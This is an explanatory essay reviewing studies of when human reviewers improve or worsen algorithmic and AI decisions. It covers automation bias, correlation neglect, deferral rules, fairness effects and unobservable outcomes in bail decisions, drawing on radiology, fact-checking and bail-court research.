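A fixed rule, instead of a person, can choose whether to use the human's or the AI's answer, which stops anybody from overriding good answers on a whim. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, May 2026) tested such rules on questions about science, factual claims, long documents and deception, using GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, and more than 420 people without special expertise. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9%. The best rules used the people's answers only when the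 AI was unsure, and scored 69.3%.

A gain of 0.4 points is about four questions, and the study was far too small to distinguish it from zero. The gain was small partly because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect rule could have reached about 78%. The gain was also small because the rules relied on confidence to find those questions, and the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. People also had the most to offer on those tasks. In one of them, people noticed attempts at social manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats, and people scored slightly higher.

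Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where the AI was unsure. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came on questions the AI had answered correctly, where people's accuracy rose by 17 points. On questions the AI had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5 points, which could be chance. People were mostly adopting the AI's right answers, which the system would have given without them. Experts might do much better on the science questions.

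### Changing predictions for no good reason

The simplest way to make an accurate system's decisions worse is to keep adjusting them. Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, asked 292 people in Switzerland, mostly students, to predict how American high-school students had ranked in a national mathematics test. For each of 20 students, they saw nine facts, such as family background and favorite subject, and a prediction from either a statistical model or another person. Sele and Chugunova chose almost identical predictions from the two sources and told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

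In the experiment, 108 of the participants were assigned to a group in which the system's predictions took effect unchanged. The other 184 could adjust the predictions, and did so 63% of the time, by about 11 percentiles. The unadjusted predictions missed the true rank by 17.4 percentiles on average, compared with 18.0 for the group that could make changes, so the changes made the predictions slightly less accurate. The participants who could make changes were also more confident in their predictions than those who could not.

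These participants adjusted 60% of the predictions that were wrong by 26 percentiles or more, compared with 64% of the better ones, and they made smaller adjustments to the worse predictions. A person who changes good predictions slightly may do no harm if they reliably catch the terrible ones, which these participants did not do.

The experiment's design made this result likely. A prediction misses by a wide margin when a student does far better or worse than their profile suggests. Participants saw only the profile, so they had no equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, a decisive fact missing from the formula. The experiment is good evidence against letting people adjust a prediction when they have no information beyond the model's inputs, but weak evidence about a caseworker who has met the claimant.

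Being able to adjust the model's output did make participants more willing to use it. When choosing between the model and the other person, they chose the model about 73% of the time if they knew they could adjust its output, up from 66%. Where staff are free to ignore a model, letting them adjust its output might therefore improve decisions overall by getting them to use it, but this benefit doesn't apply when the alternative is full automation.

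### Counting the same evidence twice

Radiologists often know things that software doesn't. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved the radiologists' performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

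Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. The second mistake, called correlation neglect, can lead even a careful radiologist to override the AI and make the decision worse.

Suppose software analyzes an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance of disease, based on a shadow on the lung and many other features. The radiologist notices the same shadow, which on its own doubles the odds of disease. If the radiologist treats the shadow as new information and doubles the software's odds, the estimate rises to 57%, and a patient whom the software would have cleared gets a diagnosis. This is a mistake because the software's estimate already included the shadow. The same adjustment would have been justified for an equally strong piece of evidence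 from the patient's history that the software didn't have.

This is hard for radiologists to correct themselves because they know what they have seen but usually not what the software has used, so they can't easily tell which of their reasons are new. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, it is best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Their August 2026 draft reports the same pattern of results.

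Other evidence gives this proposal a little support. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was slightly positive but could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, but those experiments may differ from the others in many ways. The rules that Xu and colleagues tried show that dividing the cases achieves little if nobody can tell which ones to give to people.

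### Accepting wrong answers

People also make the opposite mistake and accept wrong answers. This automation bias has probably received more attention than any other failing of the human in the loop. In a laboratory study included in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

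Training in AI does not seem to prevent the problem. In the trial described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% of them did. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered ChatGPT answers without errors scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered answers with planted errors scored 73.3%.

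Both experiments compare bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. Some of the gap is the benefit of good advice, so neither experiment shows how much worse the doctors did with bad advice than they would have done unaided.

Automation bias alone cannot make decisions worse than they would be under full automation. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from software, the patient gets the same diagnosis the software would have given alone. The doctor has wasted some time and failed to catch the error, but has not added one. Only harmful overrides can push accuracy below the software's. Evidence of widespread automation bias is therefore a good reason to doubt that the people in the loop are useful, but it does not show that removing them would improve accuracy.

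In one recent trial, the same doctors made both mistakes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. But they had set its recommendations by hand to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the picture from a different recording, as a further clue that the system was malfunctioning.

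While the AI was 90% accurate, the physicians' final answers were right 81% of the time, so they overrode good advice too often. As the AI became less accurate, they were right more often than the AI but less often than physicians working without it. By the last ten recordings, they were right 58% of the time. Only one in eight mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did when Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes.

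Keeping these physicians in the loop lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 points when the AI failed completely. On those two figures alone, their involvement would improve accuracy overall if the AI were in total failure more than about an eighth of the time. Hospitals would want to avoid a system that failed that often, and being wrong in every case is an unusual kind of failure. Schlicker and colleagues also point out that hospitals and developers can watch for malfunctions across thousands of patients, which a busy doctor cannot do.

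The physicians got no feedback during the task, but seeing patients' outcomes might not have alerted them. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested something close to this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. Their AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians gave the treatment and saw results showing that all the patients were equally sensitive, yet they struggled to learn that the AI's labels were wrong.

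### Does it help to decide first?

A popular remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the algorithm's. In theory, this keeps them thinking and gives them something to compare the advice with. Schlicker and colleagues designed their trial to test this by having half of the physicians classify each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation, with the option to change their answer afterward. This did not improve their results overall, and on the last ten recordings, when the AI was always wrong, they did worse (52%) than the physicians who saw the recommendation first (65%). With 24 physicians in each group, that gap could be due to chance, but the trial should have shown a benefit if deciding first were a strong protection.

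These physicians' confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI over the course of the trial, although their unaided answers did not get worse. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the physicians doubted themselves as their disagreements with the AI increased, because they had heard it was 96% accurate.

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that the benefit of judging a case before seeing an AI's assessment can disappear within minutes, once people see the assessment. They asked 150 people in Spain to judge the guilt of three defendants from witness statements, with an AI that was wrong about the last one. Of the people who judged that defendant before seeing the AI's assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw it first. The first group then saw the assessment and could confirm or change their judgments.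 Only 43% of their final verdicts were right, compared with 34% at the same step for people who had seen the assessment from the start, a difference that chance could explain. Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the AI's wrong assessment, but many of the others answered "medium", which was also wrong.

Other trials, including two that Agudo and colleagues describe, have found that deciding first does help. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. Those who answered first were less likely to follow wrong advice, though some still did. Green and Chen asked people to estimate whether defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. People who gave one estimate before seeing the algorithm's and another afterwards were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate from the start or never saw it.

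Doctors working with an accurate AI may do slightly worse than the AI alone. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American clinicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 that set out where its diagnoses and theirs agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they assessed the case before seeing the AI's analysis, and 85% when they saw the analysis first. The difference between the last two scores could be chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, so the clinicians did not outperform it even with a system designed for collaboration, although that gap could also be chance.

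| Task | How good the advice was | Final score, advice first | Final score, own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart tracings (Cabitza and colleagues) | 70% accurate | 82–83% | 63–69% |
| Written cases (Everett and colleagues) | 87% on average | 85% | 82% |
| Heart sounds, last ten (Schlicker and colleagues) | always wrong | 65% | 52% |
| Third defendant (Agudo and colleagues) | wrong | 34% | 43% |

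The conflicting results make some sense. Seeing advice first makes people more deferential, and Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study that found this among physicians as well as laypeople. Whether deference helps depends on whether the advice is right, so the more accurate the system, the more a hospital stands to lose by making doctors form their own view first. That doesn't explain the heart-sound results, where the advice was as bad as it could be and deciding first still didn't help.

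Having clinicians decide first can also fail if their answers influence the AI's. When clinicians in Everett and colleagues' trial went first, their answers were usually in the AI's input when it produced an analysis that was meant to be independent. A clinician who took the AI's agreement as confirmation would have been counting their own opinion twice. In a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had gone first.

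A rule that simply told officials to decide first could therefore raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. It may still be worth having for other reasons, such as maintaining doctors' skills or recording what they would have done alone.

### Adding bias

A person can also bring back a disparity that the algorithm's designers had removed. The usual way to stop an algorithm from treating men and women differently is to withhold gender from it. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) shows that this can backfire when a person makes the final decision. In their model, the person starts with a belief about how much two groups differ and revises it after seeing the algorithm's prediction.

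In a hypothetical case, two groups of candidates look alike on paper, but their true average scores differ by 2 points. The person assessing them believes the gap is 10 points. An algorithm can report one average of past scores for everyone or a separate average for each group. If its output is used directly, the first version treats the groups identically and the second reproduces the 2-point gap.

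Now let the person decide. The single average may convince them that candidates in general are better or worse than they thought, but it contains no information about the difference between the groups. They move both estimates by the same amount and the gap stays at 10. The separate averages do contain that information, and in the model the person's new gap is a weighted average of the old belief and the truth:

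**gap in decisions = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap**

The weight is w = (n/2)τ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²), where n is the number of past scores (half from each group), σ is the standard deviation of individual scores, and τ measures how unsure the person is about each group's average. With 24 past scores, a σ of 10 and a τ of 5, w is 0.75 and the gap shrinks to 4 points.

| Average gap in decisions between the groups | Algorithm alone | Person with the algorithm |
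|---|---|---|
| Algorithm ignores group | 0 | 10 |
| Algorithm uses group | 2 | 4 |

So the algorithm that is fairer by this measure when it runs alone leads to the less fair decisions when a person uses it. This reversal depends on the person exaggerating the difference between the groups. Someone who wrongly believed there was no difference would treat the groups equally if shown the single average, but would introduce a gap of 1.5 points if shown the separate averages.

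Gillis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which participants estimated how well people had done on a mathematics test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of similar test-takers. For some participants, that average combined men and women, and for others it covered only the test-taker's gender. The women had done better than the men, but participants who saw the combined average rated the women lower than the men. Those who saw separate averages rated the two about equally.

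In preliminary results, participants rated women lower overall because they misjudged how education and age relate to test scores among women and among men. They did not rate women lower than men with the same profile, so the cause differed somewhat from the one in the model. An audit that looks for prejudiced individuals could therefore find none even though the disparity remains.

People can also introduce bias by choosing when to follow an algorithm. In another experiment that Agudo and colleagues describe, Green and Chen found that participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk. An algorithm with equal error rates for both groups could still lead to unequal decisions if people corrected its mistakes about only one group.

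Making an algorithm fairer can still help when a person is involved. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* covers a study from August 2026 in which a model with a built-in fairness constraint improved accuracy and reduced differences in diagnosis between skin tones. But an audit of the algorithm alone can't show whether the change will help or hurt. In Gillis and colleagues' model, such an audit would have approved the version that left the groups 10 points apart and rejected the one that brought them to within 4.

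## How does the line shift with the algorithm's skill and the kind of case?

An override count applies only to the people and the algorithm it measured. Replacing the algorithm with a better one can turn a useful reviewer into a harmful one. Whether a reviewer helps also depends on how much of the algorithm's information the reviewer already has.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from either one, taken by itself, means only a 6.5% chance of disease, because healthy people far outnumber sick ones. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%.

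Now suppose the doctor and the AI both rely on the same shadow on the X-ray, so they always flag the same people. The second flag adds no information, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes the AI's flag as independent confirmation will think it is 83%, and will treat about 14 healthy people for every sick one. This is correlation neglect, the mistake radiologists made in the 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues.

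### A model of shared information

Amin and colleagues built a model to work out when this mistake outweighs the benefit of the AI's advice. In the model, a person and an AI each estimate a number, such as how many days a patient will need in the hospital, and the loss is the square of the error. Each has a set of small clues, all equally reliable. The model measures information by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the estimate, so twice as many clues give twice the precision. It has four ingredients:

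- p is the precision of the prior, meaning what anyone would guess before learning about this patient;
- h is the precision of the person's clues;
- a is the precision of the AI's clues, which serves as the measure of its skill;
- λ is the overlap, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. (It has nothing to do with the λ in Ferrario and colleagues' cost formula.)

The person's expected loss alone is 1/(p + h), and the AI's is 1/(p + a). A person who sees the AI's estimate averages it with the prior and their own estimate, giving each a weight equal to its precision. That is the best possible method if the AI's clues are all new. If some are not, the person counts those clues twice, and the expected loss is

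**loss = 1/(p + h + a) + 2λa/(p + h + a)²**

The first term is the loss if every clue from the AI were new to the person. The second is the penalty for overlap. Part of this penalty is unavoidable, because a clue the person already has adds no information, and the rest comes from double-counting.

Comparing this loss with the person's loss alone shows when assistance helps. It does so when

**a > (p + h)(2λ − 1)**

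Here p + h is all the information the person had before seeing the AI's estimate, and 2λ − 1 is the share of the AI's clues that overlap with the person's minus the share that are new. If fewer than half overlap, the right-hand side is negative, and even a weak AI helps. If more than half do, the AI has to be skilled enough to make up for the double-counting.

The AI alone does better than the person with the AI when

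**2λa(p + a) > h(p + h + a)**

The right-hand side grows with the person's own information, which is the reason to involve them. The left-hand side grows with the overlap and even faster with the AI's skill, because a more skilled AI gives the person more shared clues to count twice. Solving for a gives the threshold that Amin and colleagues report:

**a > [h − 2λp + √((h − 2λp)² + 8λh(p + h))] / 4λ**

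To be the best of the three options, the AI must also beat the unaided person, which simply requires a > h.

Suppose the prior and the person both have a precision of 1. An AI with a skill of 1 is then exactly as accurate as the person. The table shows which arrangement has the lowest loss as the AI's skill rises.

| Overlap (λ) | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
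|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | never | below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 0.67 | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 0.85 | below 1 | never | above 1 |

With an overlap of 0.67, a weak AI makes the person worse, a somewhat better one helps, and one only slightly more skilled than the person should work alone. With an overlap of 0.85, the two should not work together at any level of AI skill. The cut-off between these two cases is an overlap of 1/2 + h/(2(p + h)), which is 0.75 here and rises as the person becomes more expert.

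Accuracy alone can't distinguish these situations. In the next table, the AI is always exactly as accurate as the person, and only the overlap between their clues changes. The last column shows the loss for an ideal person who knows which clues overlap and counts each clue once.

| Overlap (λ) | Either alone | Together, with double-counting | Together, combined perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
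| 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

At the overlap in the middle row, working together reduces the loss by less than 4% at best. A hospital would have trouble justifying a doctor's time for that gain, even though it technically counts as complementarity.

The model is simplified in that it covers numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no decisions, and it assumes that people know exactly how reliable they and the AI are and make only one mistake. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in real workplaces to future research, but their definition suggests a method, because the overlap, λ, is also the slope of a line that predicts the AI's error from the person's. If the AI overestimates a hospital stay by 4.5 days, on average, when the unaided doctor overestimates it by 10, the overlap is 0.45. This method requires a record of what the doctor would have decided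 alone, which the override count does not.

### Does automation always win in the end?

In every row of the first table, the AI alone is best once it is skilled enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, and much of their argument depends on that condition.

An ideal person who counted each clue once would never do worse than the AI alone, and would do better if they had even one clue it lacked. In the model, then, the only reason to remove people is that they misuse the AI's estimate. Amin and colleagues suggest training people to allow for overlap, designing displays that separate new information from old, and building AI to predict what people tend to miss. But at an overlap of 0.85, even perfect use of the AI reduces the loss only from 0.50 to 0.48. A hospital could reasonably decide that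 this gain isn't worth the training, let alone the doctor's time on every case.

The conclusion also assumes that the AI can get enough information to cross the threshold. Amin and colleagues divide clues into those an AI can access, such as test results, and those it can't, such as some of what a doctor notices at the bedside. Once the AI has all the accessible clues, it can't improve further.

To see how this could keep the doctor useful, let a precision of 1 stand for 100 clues. With an overlap of 0.45, the AI needs more than 155 clues to do better alone than the doctor does using it. If it can access 60 of the doctor's 100 clues, and those 60 are 45% of everything it can access, it can never have more than about 133. The doctor therefore continues to improve the result despite double-counting. If the AI could access 90 of the doctor's clues at the same overlap, its limit would be 200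 and it would eventually do better alone. The break-even point is about 70 of the doctor's clues.

Whether automation is unavoidable therefore depends on how much of the person's information is unavailable to the AI. A radiologist who sees only the image that the software analyzes has very little such information. A caseworker who has met the claimant may have a lot, unless the AI has a recording of the interview. Adding that recording would raise the limit on the AI's skill and probably the overlap too, so an earlier finding about the caseworker would no longer hold.

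### Dividing the cases

The model uses one value for overlap and one for skill across a whole task, but both can vary from one patient to the next. It might therefore be better to divide the cases, giving some to the algorithm and the rest to a person.

The traditional way to divide cases between an algorithm and a person is to have the algorithm hand over any case it is unsure about. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) showed why this isn't enough. Suppose software that detects melanoma is often wrong about a rare, unpigmented type. If the doctor is wrong about that type even more often, the software should make the decision despite its uncertainty. Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", which trains the algorithm to hand over the cases that the particular person receiving them is likely to handle better.

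Madras and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated decision-maker that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It was less accurate overall than the algorithm because they had reversed 30% of its predictions about younger defendants. The algorithm learned to refer fewer of those defendants to it, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. This shows that the less accurate party can still be worth consulting, but the test was generous to the decision-maker. It was another program, and unlike a judge, it had been told whether the defendant went on to commit a violent crime.

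Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every error counts the same. The algorithm should hand a case to a person when the person is at least as likely as the algorithm to be right about cases like it. An algorithm that is 60% likely to be right should therefore keep a case that people get right 55% of the time, while one that is 90% likely to be right should hand over a case that people get right 95% of the time. A hospital can also add a penalty for each case sent to a doctor, which makes the algorithm keep more of them.

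Mozannar and Sontag show that applying this rule can fail when developers train the algorithm, separately estimate how often people are right, and then compare the two. In their example, people judge the majority of cases perfectly, and a simple algorithm could learn to judge the rest well. But if it is trained on every case, it has to fit both groups and judges neither well. They therefore train the algorithm and the deferral rule together, so that the algorithm is fitted mainly to the cases people get wrong.

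Under this arrangement, the person doesn't see the AI's answer on the cases they decide, so they cannot count its evidence twice or accept its mistakes. They also cannot override the AI on the cases it decides.

### What happened when people tried it

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, developed a simpler way to choose which cases to automate and tested it on fact-checking. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false, and could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024, and it had no internet access. The researchers calibrated its probabilities to match how often statements were true.

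The method needs one curve, V(x), which shows how often people judge correctly when they see that the AI puts the probability that a statement is true at x. If the AI acted alone, it would be right with probability x when it called the statement true and 1 − x when it called it false. The rule is to automate the judgment when the larger of those two numbers is higher than V(x), and otherwise give it to a person.

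In the first stage, 1,501 people who saw the AI's probability for every statement were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But whether people did better than the AI depended heavily on how confident it was. When the AI put the probability at 50%, no better than chance, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, people would have done better to follow it.

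Agarwal and colleagues then tested five arrangements on new participants. In two of the arrangements, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest.

| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| Split, people don't see the AI's probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
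| Split, people see the AI's probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(The fifth arrangement, which showed people only one of three levels of probability for every statement, did about as well as showing them the exact figure. The times are averages that count automated statements as zero.)

Involving a person in every decision lowered accuracy by a point compared with the AI alone. Dividing the statements between people and the AI beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and took less than half as much human time as reviewing everything. Nearly all the benefit came from choosing who decided which statements. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they decided added only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

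Combining the AI's probabilities with people's own answers more cleverly would have gained little. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best possible combination would have scored 75.3%. They traced people's failure to follow the AI mostly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting distrust of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment had the opposite problem, so training that helps one group may do nothing for the other.

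The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This is unlikely to hold when people and the AI share much of their information, which is also when correlation neglect does the most damage. In the fact-checking experiment, people's assessments were only weakly correlated with the AI's after controlling for whether the statement was true (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones), and the predictions for all five arrangements were within 1.6 points of the results. A hospital whose doctors and software read the same scans would have to test the split directly.

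### What a better AI changes

Because V(x) describes people rather than the AI, Agarwal and colleagues could estimate what would happen with a newer model without recruiting new participants. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and gave it web search.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 74.1% | 83.0% |
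| Best split | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

On these estimates, requiring a person to decide every statement is roughly harmless with the older model but lowers accuracy by more than three points with the newer one. The best split still sends about 139 of every 1,000 statements to people, but their work adds only three or four correct answers.

Even this small benefit may be overstated. Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of the newer model's apparent errors and found that 12 were due to wrong or ambiguous answers in the database. If that sample is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%, and some of the changes counted as human corrections would not fix real errors. Their estimate of the benefit also assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did with the old one.

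The cut-offs of 33% and 69% stay the same in this calculation, because they depend on how well people do at each probability, but the number of statements between them changes. A law that listed specific tasks would therefore go out of date with each new model. A rule that sends people all cases within a certain range of calibrated confidence could last longer, although somebody would have to recalibrate each new model and check that people still behave as before.

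### Confident mistakes

If people review only the cases where the AI has low confidence, they can't catch the errors it makes with high confidence. How much this matters depends on how well the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy.

A model's confidence sometimes tracks its accuracy well. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports on a language model that got about 89 of 1,218 test prompts wrong. A reviewer who checked only the 243 answers with the lowest confidence, a fifth of the total, would have seen about 64 of those errors, or almost three quarters. The other 25 were among the 975 answers left unchecked, an error rate of 2.6% compared with 7.3% overall. Whether 2.6% is acceptable depends on the stakes.

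The same approach can fail completely when the data differ from what the AI was trained on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images and found that, under such conditions, about a tenth of the test samples were confident errors. As the images became less familiar, the benefit of setting aside the least confident 10% of answers fell to zero. For the most overconfident models it became negative, meaning the answers set aside were more accurate than those kept. A hospital that relied on the AI's confidence to detect such a problem would therefore miss it.

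Training a separate deferral rule does not reliably solve this. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) used images to compare learned deferral rules with methods based on the AI's own uncertainty. The learned rules started well but soon got worse as they deferred more images, and one appeared to have learned an irrelevant shortcut. The uncertainty methods were better at choosing which images to defer, but they were all overconfident, and a small change in the threshold could make them defer everything.

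Good average calibration can also hide problems with rare conditions. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites work by Lechuga Lopez and colleagues in which letting a model abstain was harmful for under-represented conditions, even though its confidence looked accurate overall. This is a reason to check calibration separately for each condition before automating any decisions.

Meehl's broken leg example is the hardest case for any of these systems. A formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema, but it has no data on his broken leg, so its confidence is no lower than usual. A system that refers only low-confidence cases to people would therefore automate the prediction and never consult the observer who has seen the plaster cast. Mozannar and Sontag recognize this difficulty, since their algorithm has to decide when to consult an expert without access to what the expert knows. It can learn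 that experts do well on a certain type of case, but not that this particular professor has a broken leg.

An institution could let staff remove a case from automated processing if they can name the fact that the algorithm lacks. It could also have people check a random sample of the high-confidence decisions. Among the 975 accepted answers in the example, a random check of 100 would find two or three errors on average, which is enough to show that the problem exists but not to measure it precisely.

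### What deferral does to the person

Two experiments suggest that people decide the cases they receive differently than they would have without an AI, contrary to what most designs for splitting cases assume.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and an AI predicted each condition separately. When a prediction was wrong, clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the prediction. Other clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong predictions. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but these clinicians failed to give needed treatments more often than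 clinicians with no AI.

Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so their system caught every wrong one, which no real system could do. They had also made clinicians confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Perhaps some clinicians still took a deferral as a sign that nothing was wrong. Undertreating these patients may be more dangerous than overtreating them, so a hospital that looked only at accuracy could approve a harmful change.

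The mix of cases can affect people too. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) found that deferral systems send people a disproportionate share of whatever is rare in the training data. In the chest X-ray data, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. Systems that passed on roughly 10% of all images to people passed on between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

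Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. People who got an even mix classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, but when nine in ten of the images were smooth, they got only 62% of them right. The same happened in reverse when most of the galaxies were not smooth. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that people expected a more even mix and, after a long run of identical answers, began to doubt themselves and switch answers. Professionals who know their field may be less affected, and telling people what mix to expect might help. Similarly, in the split where people didn't see individual probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues told them that 57% of the statements they would receive were true. But a doctor's past accuracy on ordinary patients is a poor predictor of their accuracy on the patients an algorithm selects for them, so a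 hospital that wants to know whether its split works has to measure the doctor on those patients.

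## Can the test be run where the true outcome is hidden?

Counting right and harmful overrides works for X-rays because an ultrasound shows which children were ill. Many public decisions lack such a check because the decision itself determines whether anyone sees the outcome. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this problem selective labels, and *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) lists loans, school and job admissions, and healthcare as other examples.

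### Overrides that nobody can score

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing or detaining each defendant and a judge makes the final decision.

| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | What the records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Whether the defendant got into trouble |
| Detain | Release (lenient override) | Whether the defendant got into trouble, so an auditor can score the override |
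| Release | Detain (harsh override) | Nothing, so an auditor cannot score the override |
| Detain | Detain | Nothing, but there is no override to score |

An auditor who left out the harsh overrides could get a badly misleading result. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges released 54% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining. On the paper's figures, about 29% of those released then missed court or were arrested again, so an auditor who simply counted these outcomes would judge roughly seven in ten lenient overrides right. But the judges also detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. These harsh overrides made up slightly more than half of the total, because the algorithm recommended release far more often than detention. No record shows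 how many of them were right.

The auditor can't fill in the missing outcomes by assuming that detained defendants would have behaved like released ones, because judges decide whom to detain based partly on facts that the records leave out.

### An error or a different goal?

Even when the outcome is visible, an apparent error may be a deliberate choice. A judge who releases a single parent with a high risk of missing a hearing may agree with the algorithm about the risk but think it worth taking. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequities, which an algorithm that predicts something else would ignore.

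Some of the other goals are less admirable. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then went back to normal. Pretrial misconduct barely changed, so the judges were probably protecting themselves rather than predicting better. Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations raised the number of lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30–40%, perhaps because judges get less blame if things go wrong when they have followed a recommendation.

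An evaluator can deal with this by choosing a setting where the law allows only one goal, or by scoring the same decisions against several goals to see whether the result changes. The 2023 study of the mid-Atlantic city did both. Bail judges there may consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or an arrest for a new crime. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

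### What happened in the bail courts

Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had made the decisions. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed. Alternatively, the share jailed could fall by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

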